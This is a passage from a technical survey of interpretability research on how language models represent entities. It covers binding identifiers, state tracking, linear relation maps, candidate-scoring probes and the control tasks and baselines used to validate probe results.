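The $f$ terms encode "Alice" or "France", and the $b$ terms encode only which pair the word belongs to. When the question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches his.

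If this is right, swapping the identifiers should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 samples to estimate $\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$, the difference between the identifiers of the second and first countries. They added $\Delta_A$ to the states at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", leaving the text unchanged. They did the same for the names with a separate difference vector. The table shows the accuracy of the original LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, counting an answer as correct if it matches the text.

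| Identifiers swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The score compares only the two answers in the text, so a model that could not tell the two people apart would get about half of them right. An accuracy near zero means LLaMA consistently placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both sets of identifiers restored the original pairs, and random vectors had no effect. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the identifiers, whereas Sakata and colleagues' clusters mainly show that models encode information about entities.

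The identifiers carry over to other kinds of entity. Feng and Steinhardt removed the identifiers from the capitals task with three pairs in the text, which reduced accuracy to chance (0.33), and then inserted identifiers estimated from other tasks. Those from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own. Those from a task with longer attributes, based on short biographies, reached only 0.47. A vector that works for both Alice and a coloured square can hardly encode facts about Alice. It distinguishes her from Bob within one prompt, and the model can attach information to it without encoding anything that would identify her outside that prompt. Some philosophers describe mental files in similar terms.

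Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tried, and the swaps worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model directly ties the attribute to the entity, without a shared identifier.

Two or three pairs make an easy test, however. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that a model can look up an answer in three ways. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The researchers patch in the hidden state at the end of a different prompt, in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and which asks what Ann loves. The answer then reveals what the patched state encoded:

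- "Jam" means that it encoded a place in the list, since jam is second in the original text.
- "Ale" means that it encoded the name in the question, since Ann loves ale in the original.
- "Pie" means that it encoded a pointer to the answer itself.

Place in the list almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the start or end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many others came from neighbouring groups, and the name and the pointer had more influence. A formula combining all three matched the output probabilities of a small Gemma model with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for place in the list alone. Finding clean identifiers for Alice and Bob therefore doesn't show that such identifiers would keep 20 people apart.

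### Entities that change

Entities in a text also move and change, and a model has to recognise that the beaker someone has just emptied is the one that was full a sentence ago. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early claim that models track entities through such changes. They studied BART and T5, whose encoders read text in both directions, so a hidden state at the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. They trained the models further on stories about beakers and on a text-based adventure game, then trained linear probes to recover each entity's final state from the hidden states at its mentions.

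The table gives the results for T5. An entity counts as correct only if the probe gets everything about it right, and a situation counts as correct only if every entity in it is correct.

| Test | Beakers: entities | Beakers: whole situations | Game: entities | Game: whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
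| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The probe beats the baselines, though only modestly for single beakers, and it seldom recovers the whole situation. Where the information can be found also depends on the task. When the probe read another beaker's description, it did little better than guessing the most common state. In the game, reading the mention of a different object lowered its score by only one to three percentage points, so a successful readout at "chest" doesn't mean that the information belongs specifically to the chest.

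Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use these states. They took a text in which someone drains the first beaker, and replaced the encoding of the second beaker's description with the encoding from a text in which someone drains the second beaker. If the model uses the encodings, it should now treat both beakers as empty. The replacement raised the share of T5's next instructions that fitted two empty beakers from 38% to 75%.

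Models like GPT and Llama read only from left to right, so they can't update an earlier mention. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, asked whether such models build up a running record of the situation instead. Their texts place objects in seven boxes and then put in, remove or move some of them. In one example, Box 1 starts with a peach, someone puts in a watch, and someone moves an apple there from Box 0. Someone also removes a jar from Box 2. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the researchers trained three sets of linear probes on the hidden state at this final "the":

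- Global probes predict where each of 100 possible objects is, or that it isn't in any box. They should place the peach, watch and apple in Box 1, the clock in Box 2, and so on.
- Local probes predict only whether each object is in the box that the question asks about. They should say yes to the peach, watch and apple and no to the clock.
- Mention probes predict whether the text has mentioned each object at all. They should also say yes to the jar.

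On objects mentioned in the text, the local probes for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model were right almost 90% of the time, with chance at 50%. The mention probes also did well. The global probes stayed below 30%, with chance at about 12%, and even that may overstate how much the state encodes about the other boxes. If the objects are spread evenly, a probe with access only to the contents of Box 1 would get one-seventh of the objects right, plus another seventh by guessing among the other six boxes, for a total of 29%.

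Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once the question is clear, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. Probes at the box numbers in earlier sentences didn't find an up-to-date list of each box's contents. Probes for the box's earlier contents peaked at about the same depth as probes for its final contents, so the model doesn't seem to replay the changes from layer to layer.

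This doesn't flatly contradict the 2021 result. Li and colleagues read each entity at its own mentions, in encoders trained further on the same kind of text, and their probes also had trouble with whole situations. CodeLlama is also a weak example of a model that tracks entities. With the plain prompts used for the probes, it listed a box's full contents correctly less than a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 got 91% right after one change to the box when given two worked examples first, but it wasn't probed under those conditions. A model that does the task well, as current frontier models may, could use a different method.

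How do these models answer at all without a running record? For objects that someone puts in a box, Tang and colleagues traced a chain of attention heads:

1. In early layers, heads at the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1" gather information about that phrase, including where the watch appears in the text.
2. When the final sentence mentions Box 1, heads in the middle layers look back to earlier mentions of that number and pass these positions on to the last token.
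3. Heads in later layers look up the positions and raise the scores of the objects found there.

The model handles the removal of an object differently, by marking the object's own token with a kind of "removed" tag that later lowers the object's score relative to the others. Probes could read the removal at both the object and the box number, but erasing it changed the answer only when done at the object. The tag that affects the answer is therefore not tied to a box, and the model can leave the object out of its answer about any box.

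This still gives the right answer in the original texts, where no two boxes hold the same object, objects are removed only from the box they are in, and no removed object returns. Tang and colleagues wrote texts that break each of these conditions. When a text said to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 49%. When an object was removed and then put in another box, CodeLlama left it out in 62% of cases, but Llama 3.1 in only 1%. Other texts had one pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, removed the pill from Box 0, and asked about Box 3. CodeLlama left out the remaining pill in 56% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 27%. Erasing the tag at the best layer restored the pill to the answer in nearly three quarters of these failures, so the models had usually kept the information that Box 3 held a pill, but had applied the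 removal of one pill to both.

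## Testing which facts about an entity are encoded

The prompt supplies every fact about the pills and boxes, but facts about a real singer or company have to come from a model's training. Researchers read such facts from hidden states in three main ways, which differ in the probe's input, what they train and what counts as success.

| Method | Input | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute classifier | Hidden state at a name, or at a later point in a biography | One classifier per attribute, trained on people whose attributes are known | Share of new people whose attribute it gets right |
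| Linear relation map | Hidden state at a name | No classifier, only an average of the model's own derivatives over a few examples | Share of new names for which the map and the model give the same first token |
| Candidate scoring | Hidden state after a question and a proposed answer | One classifier that separates right answers from wrong ones | Share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher |

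### Attribute classifiers on invented biographies

It is hard to find out what a model has read about a real person, and a name like Jean Marais hints at some of the facts being tested. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided both problems by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A program drew the first five at random, independently of one another and of the name, so the name Anya Briar Forger gives no hint that she went to MIT. The employer determines the city of work, so everyone employed by Meta works in Menlo Park. Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and the program chose each sentence from about 50 templates.

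In the simplest training set, each person has one biography, with the attributes always in the same order. In a richer one, each person has five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. Most of the models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They memorised either kind of text almost perfectly, and when given a biography up to an attribute, they correctly predicted the start of that attribute more than 99% of the time.

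Allen-Zhu and Li further trained the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and then tested them on questions about the other half. Models that had seen one biography per person got 9.7% right, compared with 96.6% for models that had seen five shuffled biographies per person.

Position-based probing helps explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the frozen model a biography and recorded the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. In "Anya Briar Forger was born on", for example, the state at "on" comes before all six attributes. For each position, they trained a separate linear classifier to predict each attribute still to come. They trained the classifiers on half of the people and scored them on the first token of each answer. The table gives the percentage correct at the first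 position, where the model has read little more than the name.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest value | One biography | Five rewordings, same order | Five rewordings, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 2.5 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 100 |
| University | 37.0 | 38.0 | 44.0 | 100 |
| Employer | 1.5 | about 2 | 5.5 | 99.9 |

(Guessing does well on universities because so many of them begin with the word "University".)

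With one biography per person, the score for the employer stays near 2% until the position just before the employer's name, where it jumps to nearly 100%. The score for the city of work reaches 69% at the same position, a sentence before the biography mentions the city. Presumably the hidden state already encodes the employer there, and most employers determine the city.

In query-based probing, the model receives only the person's name, between a start token and an end token, without the biography. The classifiers read the last layer's state at the end token. A high score means that the model can retrieve the attribute from the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li found that these scores closely followed the models' accuracy on questions. If the model couldn't retrieve an attribute from the name alone after the original training, later training on questions rarely made up for it.

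Neither probe is strictly linear, because each also makes a small trainable change to the token embeddings. For query-based probing, this change adds about 816,000 trainable parameters. With real names, the probe could easily use these parameters to store clues about nationality. Here the names and attributes are independent, so training the probe on one half of the people doesn't help it predict the attributes of the other half, except by teaching it which values are common.

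### How a model can memorise a text without tying its facts to the name

A model that recites Anya's biography correctly must have stored her employer somewhere, but it may not use her name to look it up. The model is trained only to predict the next token from everything before it, and in the fixed-order biographies the employer comes after four other attributes. Two of these, the date and city of birth, are together an identifying fact for about 99% of people, because 67,200 possible dates and 200 possible cities make 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people. A model can look up the employer by date and city of birth instead of by name and make hardly any more mistakes.

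Allen-Zhu and Li call this flawed logic. The model has learned roughly that somebody born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta, so a question that mentions only Anya's name leaves out the birth date and university it needs to recall her employer. The birth date was the only attribute that always came directly after the name, and models trained on single biographies answered 33% of birth date questions correctly, far more than for any other attribute.

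Shuffling the sentences makes the lookup unreliable, because the employer may now come first, when the model has only the name to predict it from. Order seems to matter more than wording. Accuracy on questions was 70% with five copies of the same sentences in different orders, but 41% with five rewordings in the same order. Shuffling a single biography once didn't help (4.4%), presumably because each person's text still had only one order. Repeating the full name in every sentence generally helped too.

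A model that reads in both directions can fail in a similar way. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a variant of BERT on the same biographies by having it fill in missing words. It did well on birth dates and majors but badly on the other attributes. If "Bellevue" is missing from "Bellevue, WA", the state is a better clue than the person's name, so the model learns to connect the city with the state.

Training text about other people also affects accuracy. When the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, accuracy on questions about people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people hadn't changed. Adding Wikipedia articles and books instead didn't have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half with only one biography per person.

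How often a person appears in the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model ties facts to that person's name. A model may do this fairly well for someone with a single web page if the page follows the same format as thousands of pages about better-known people. The models in these experiments are tiny and the biographies unnaturally uniform, though Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with a billion-parameter model and 20 million people.

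### Linear relation maps

The biography classifiers need thousands of people with known attributes. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) instead builds a probe for each relation from eight examples, by approximating the model's own computation from the name to the answer.

GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" after some intermediate layer, and let $o$ be the state after the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the model writes "trumpet". With the rest of the prompt fixed, the computation between them is a function $o = F(s)$. It is a complicated function, but close to any one musician's state $s_i$ it is nearly a straight line:

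$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ is a matrix of derivatives, like the one in the Jacobian lens. Averaging over eight musicians gives one matrix and one offset for the whole relation:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The constant $\beta$ (2.25 for GPT-J) compensates for the matrix, which tends to underestimate how far the output moves. To apply the map to a new musician, such as the tuba player Carol Jantsch, the investigator passes the model's hidden state for her through it and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. The map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same top token.

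Hernandez and colleagues made a map for each of 47 relations, some about well-known entities and others about things like the colour of fruit. They used only facts that GPT-J completed correctly, which excluded more than half of the facts about entities. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on a majority of subjects. The maps did much worse when applied to the names' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, so they depend on information that the layers add.

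They also ran the maps backwards to find out whether GPT-J uses this information. To make it answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took the output state $o'$ for the guitarist Cat Stevens and calculated which change to Miles Davis's state would produce it:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. For the relations they examined closely, adding $\Delta s$ changed the answer about as reliably as replacing the whole state with Cat Stevens's. The edits also worked better for relations with more faithful maps (a correlation of 0.84, using the layer where edits worked best for each relation). So a faithful map probably extracts information the model uses.

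A map can also recover a fact that the model fails to state. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that assert a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then leave the same sentence unfinished. GPT-J's top answer was correct for only 2% of 11,891 prompts. The map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the correct answer for 54% and ranked it in the top three for 71%. In these cases GPT-J still encoded the fact at the subject's name, but the repeated falsehood determined its output.

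### Which relations the maps miss

The linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its CEO. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers for more than 6% of these companies. The linear maps generally did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode the answer linearly at a single layer.

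Facts that help identify a person can be harder to recover than widely shared ones. A map can recover that someone plays the guitar, which is true of thousands of people. Far fewer people share a father, and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found that the map for a person's father agreed with the model only 7.5% of the time. The model was OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. But a fact can be unique to its subject and still be easy to read. A capital belongs to just one country, and the map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5% of the time. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each map's settings using the same subjects they scored it on.

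Rohweder and colleagues think the faithfulness of the maps depends on how readily the name brings up the answer. To test this, they made a second readout that uses no information about the relation. They calculated Jacobians for the prompt "X is known for", using other entities of the same type, and recorded how highly the result ranked the model's answer to each question. They call this an entity lens, but it is more like the Jacobian lens than like the Entity Lens of Morand and colleagues. Across 28 relations, the correlation between this ranking and the faithfulness of the maps was 0.74. In six other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

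The text OLMo writes about its subjects fits this explanation. When asked for general facts, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time. But the correlation doesn't establish the cause, and simpler measures also partly predict faithfulness. For example, how often the answers occur in OLMo's training data correlates with faithfulness at 0.57.

Another of their experiments tested what a map's matrix and offset each contribute. They took 22 countries whose capital isn't the largest city, as in Australia, and made one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22. When they kept its offset but replaced its matrix with the one from the largest-city map, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The offset alone gave none. For these relations, the offset seems to determine which fact the map returns,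 while the matrix passes on information about the country that both relations can use.

The dataset accounts for some of the odd results. Faithfulness depends only on the first token, and when Rohweder and colleagues tested where people had studied, OLMo's answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that matches this answer hasn't recovered where anyone studied. Morand and colleagues avoided this problem by decoding whole names. They trained a linear map on 50 landmarks and their countries, and it produced the country's exact name for 74% of new landmarks. Countries are an easy case, though, because there are few of them and many landmarks share one.

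In other cases the model seems to recall the wrong entity. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token for his name in the relation-free readout was "whistlebl", which fits Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. If a probe fails to find the actor's profession, the reason may be that the model never recalled the actor, so it is worth decoding the entity before testing its facts.

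When a relation map fails, the model may still encode the fact, and may even encode it linearly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each relation on 80% of the subjects, tested it on the rest, and ranked the correct answer against the model's whole vocabulary. It scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, where a correct answer counts as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and so on. At the best layer, the score averaged 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. These probes learned from many more examples than the eight used to build a relation map. They could also have learned regularities in the names, and on a second dataset they had some success even with the states from before the first layer.

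### Scoring candidate answers

*Inside-Out* approaches the problem from the other end. The investigator supplies possible answers to a question, and the test is whether the right ones score higher than the wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question $q$, $B$ a set of plausible wrong ones, and $S(q,a)$ the score of answer $a$. Then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

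is the share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order. $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over different wordings of the question, although the experiments used only one. $K^*$ is stricter. It equals 1 if $K = 1$, so that every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give an average $K$ of 0.5.

The advantage of this definition is that $S$ can be anything, so the same measure applies to a model's outputs and its hidden states. *Inside-Out* compares three scores based on outputs with one based on hidden states:

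- the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it
- the output of a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer to the same question, which they got by making the model's word choice more random. Because every question had both a correct and a wrong answer, the probe couldn't succeed just by learning which questions the model tends to answer correctly.

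The test covered about 1,700 questions for each of three chat models (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. The answers are hard to guess, and they are names of people and companies, which relation maps tend to miss. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and generated one more by choosing the most likely token at each step. They added the reference answer when the model had not produced it, which was the case for 64% of questions. Another language model then marked every answer as right or wrong.

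The probe had a higher $K$ than the best output-based score for every combination of model and relation, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral if the three models count equally. Asking the model to judge the answer was always the best output-based score, and Llama's gap was small because it was particularly good at this. Much of the information that the models seldom put into an answer could therefore be obtained by asking them to judge one.

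For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the added reference answer above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also give the reference answer a probability below 1%. *Inside-Out* treats such cases as perfect knowledge that the model practically never expresses, but in 2026 other researchers challenged claims of hidden knowledge.

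The added answer probably does not stand out simply because the model would never have written it. The probe was trained with the model's own first choices as examples of right answers, so a preference for such answers would have counted against the added ones. The number of wrong answers is a bigger concern. If a model gives only four different wrong answers to a question, random scores would rank the right one first a fifth of the time. With 400 wrong answers, that would almost never happen. The 9% would be easier to interpret next to the rate expected from random scores.

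Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but in ordinary use that answer is not available to add.

### One bus, three methods

The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. *Inside-Out* gives Gemma's scores for six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58.

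| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

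Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma would usually write "BMW", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Adjusting the probabilities for length lowers $K$ to 2/8. Only the probe ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs.

The other two methods could easily give different results for the same bus. A perfectly faithful relation map would return "BMW", because a faithful map matches the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. An attribute classifier that reads the state at the end of "Volvo B58" might return "Volvo", either because Gemma encodes the manufacturer there or because the classifier has learned from other vehicles that product names often include the maker's name. All three results could be correct measurements. The map would show which answer Gemma tends to give, the classifier would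 show what an investigator can extract from the name, and the probe would show which answer scores highest once Gemma has read it.

Three details also make the perfect score less impressive. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465, and with the usual acceptance threshold of 0.5 it would reject all six candidates. The question contains the word "Volvo", which could raise the scores of both right answers. And with only six candidates, random scores would rank the two right answers above the other four one time in 15.

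Even a perfect ranking would show only that Gemma can help verify the manufacturer, not that a probe can recover it. Recovering a fact requires getting from the name to the answer, whereas a probe that verifies a fact only has to assess an answer it is given. Picking out Anya's employer from 263 equally common companies takes about 8 bits, while a yes or no to "Meta" supplies at most one. Rejecting a wrong answer requires even less, since a model may encode enough about Stellantis to rule it out without encoding who makes the bus.

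Supplying the answer also lets the model draw on what it has stored about that answer. After reading "Volvo Buses", it might recall a list of the company's buses and use that to connect the company to the B58, even if the hidden state at "Volvo B58" contains no trace of the manufacturer. Testing which facts a name brings up by itself therefore requires reading the hidden state before the answer appears. Candidate scoring is better suited to testing whether the model has stored the connection at all.

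## Checking that a positive result is real

A probe that recovers the right profession or manufacturer may have memorised its training examples, relied on clues in the spelling of a name, or found something that the model's output would have revealed anyway. An investigator can test these explanations without altering the model's hidden states. Testing whether the model uses the information takes more work, because it requires running the model again with altered states, so it makes sense to do that test last.

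### Training the probe on random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for memorisation. For a probe that predicts whether a name belongs to a musician, it would go as follows:

1. Train the probe on the real labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Give each name a random label, in roughly the same proportions as the real ones. Every mention of a name gets the same label.
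3. Train an identical probe on the same hidden states with the random labels, and measure its accuracy on the same test mentions.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

Hewitt and Liang call the version with random labels a control task, and the difference in accuracy selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random}}$$

The model can't have stored the random labels, so to get them right the probe has to memorise which label goes with which name.

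Suppose one probe gets 85% of the real labels right and 60% of the random ones, while another gets 92% and 88%. The first probe's result is better evidence about what the model encodes, despite its lower accuracy. The second probe could have reached 88% by memorising names, so its 92% is weak evidence. The first is much worse at memorising, so something else has to explain most of the 25-point gap between its scores on real and random labels.

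The second result doesn't show that the information is missing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as leaving the question open. Subtraction also slightly exaggerates the difference between the two probes, because a probe that gets 88% of random labels right can't have a selectivity above 12 points. For numerical predictions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, instead measures the proportion of the control task's error that disappears with the real labels. This measure gives 1 − 15/40, or 63%, for the first probe above and 1 − 8/12, or 33%, for the second.

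Hewitt and Liang's results include such a contrast. They trained probes to recover parts of speech, such as noun or adjective, from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

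The larger network gained a tenth of a point in accuracy but lost most of the selectivity. Shrinking it or training it on fewer examples improved selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

The score on random labels also depends on the hidden states. The linear probe did slightly worse on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity there was higher (31.4), probably because individual words are harder to tell apart in that layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) likewise questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If an early layer gives the best score for an entity's profession, that may be because names are easiest to tell apart there.

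### When the test names are new

Random labels measure memorisation only if the same names appear in training and test. If a share $r$ of the test mentions have names that the probe saw in training, and guessing gives an accuracy of $c$, the highest score it can expect on random labels is

$$r + (1 - r)\,c$$

With two equally common labels, $c$ is 50%, so the ceiling is 100% if every name recurs, 60% if a fifth of them do, and 50% if none do. The first probe's 60% in the example above is therefore reassuring only if most of the names recurred. Most entity probes require the investigator to hold out entities, and the random label of a held-out name is unrelated to anything in the training set. Every probe then scores at chance on the random labels, however easily it memorises, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance.

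Even then, a probe can learn rules that carry over to new names, such as that people with Brazilian names are often footballers. Random labels can detect such a rule only if they follow the same pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recovering only the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe recovers position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

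A probe trained to predict people's professions could be relying on their countries instead. Suppose that 80% of the Brazilians in a dataset are footballers and 80% of the Americans are actors. A probe that recovers only the country can get about 80% of new people right by predicting the most common profession for each country. If the investigator shuffles the professions among the Brazilians, and separately among the Americans, this probe should still score about 80%. A probe that recovers individual professions should score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, and the difference measures what it recovers beyond the country. The same method works for fame if names are grouped by page views and the labels are shuffled within each group.

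### Baselines that use only the text

A simpler comparison is to train a classifier on the spelling of the name instead of the hidden states. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made a similar comparison for probes that detect harmful requests, using the text of the prompts. His strongest text baseline used sequences of three to five characters, and he tested it on the same held-out groups of prompts as the probes. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on a test whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. On prompts from other sources, they beat it by 0.03 to 0.20, so a wide margin on one test set may not carry over to another. For names, short character sequences would capture clues such as an Italian surname ending or the word "Chevrolet".

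A frozen text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector and gets no further training, can catch clues from meaning that character counts miss. But with famous entities, the encoder may have learned the same facts as the model under study, from the same web pages. If the encoder matches the probe, that shows only that an investigator could have got the facts elsewhere, and the model under study may still have them. Testing with invented people avoids this problem.

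An untrained model, with the same structure but random weights, shows how much a probe can extract from the tokens of a name before the model has learned anything. It can be a strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe recovered parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The gap was larger on the random labels, where the probe got about 76% right with the untrained layers and 65% with the trained one. It had apparently relied more on the identity of individual words when the layers were untrained.

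### When the model's output is enough

The model's own output scores are another baseline. If they already separate right answers from wrong ones, a successful probe doesn't show that the model has information it fails to express. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters the premises of a logical argument and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others had one change that made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures that were not in the probe's training data.

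The model's output contained most of this information. Villuri and colleagues measured the margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO. It was positive for every conclusion but tended to be higher for valid ones, and without any probe it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold at which the answer changes to NO. Moving that threshold by an amount chosen on other argument structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had about the same effect, mostly by shifting the margins towards the threshold. In the 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, the margin scored 0.98 and the probe 0.99.

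Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for answers that are no better than chance:

| Case | Output margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Separates right from wrong | Read the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None, since there is nothing to recover |

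The logic test is mainly a case of miscalibration, though the probe's lead over the margin suggests some concealment. An example of absence is the test in which Villuri and colleagues asked the smallest model to check where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid. The margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. With two or three moves, the scores were 0.59 and 0.70, so the model had apparently worked out part of the answer. A low probe score doesn't prove absence, because a linear probe can miss information that is there.

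Their text baselines scored much lower than the probe on the logic test, with 0.76 for word overlap between premises and conclusion and 0.64 for a frozen encoder. But the probe still scored 0.82 when they removed the premises, so many invalid conclusions must have looked implausible by themselves. When the invalid conclusion only swapped two roles in the valid one, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. A similar check for an entity probe would remove the name and keep the rest of the question.

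They also tried the more common experiment, in which a model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether that answer is right. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, did as well as the probe or better. When a keyword match decided which answers counted as correct, the text features scored 0.87 and the probe 0.86. When two large language models judged the answers by a strict standard, the text features scored 0.95 and the probe 0.82 for the model with 4 billion parameters. The text features did well because these models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. Keyword matching caused a further problem because its labels depend partly on an answer's wording, which a probe can learn to predict.

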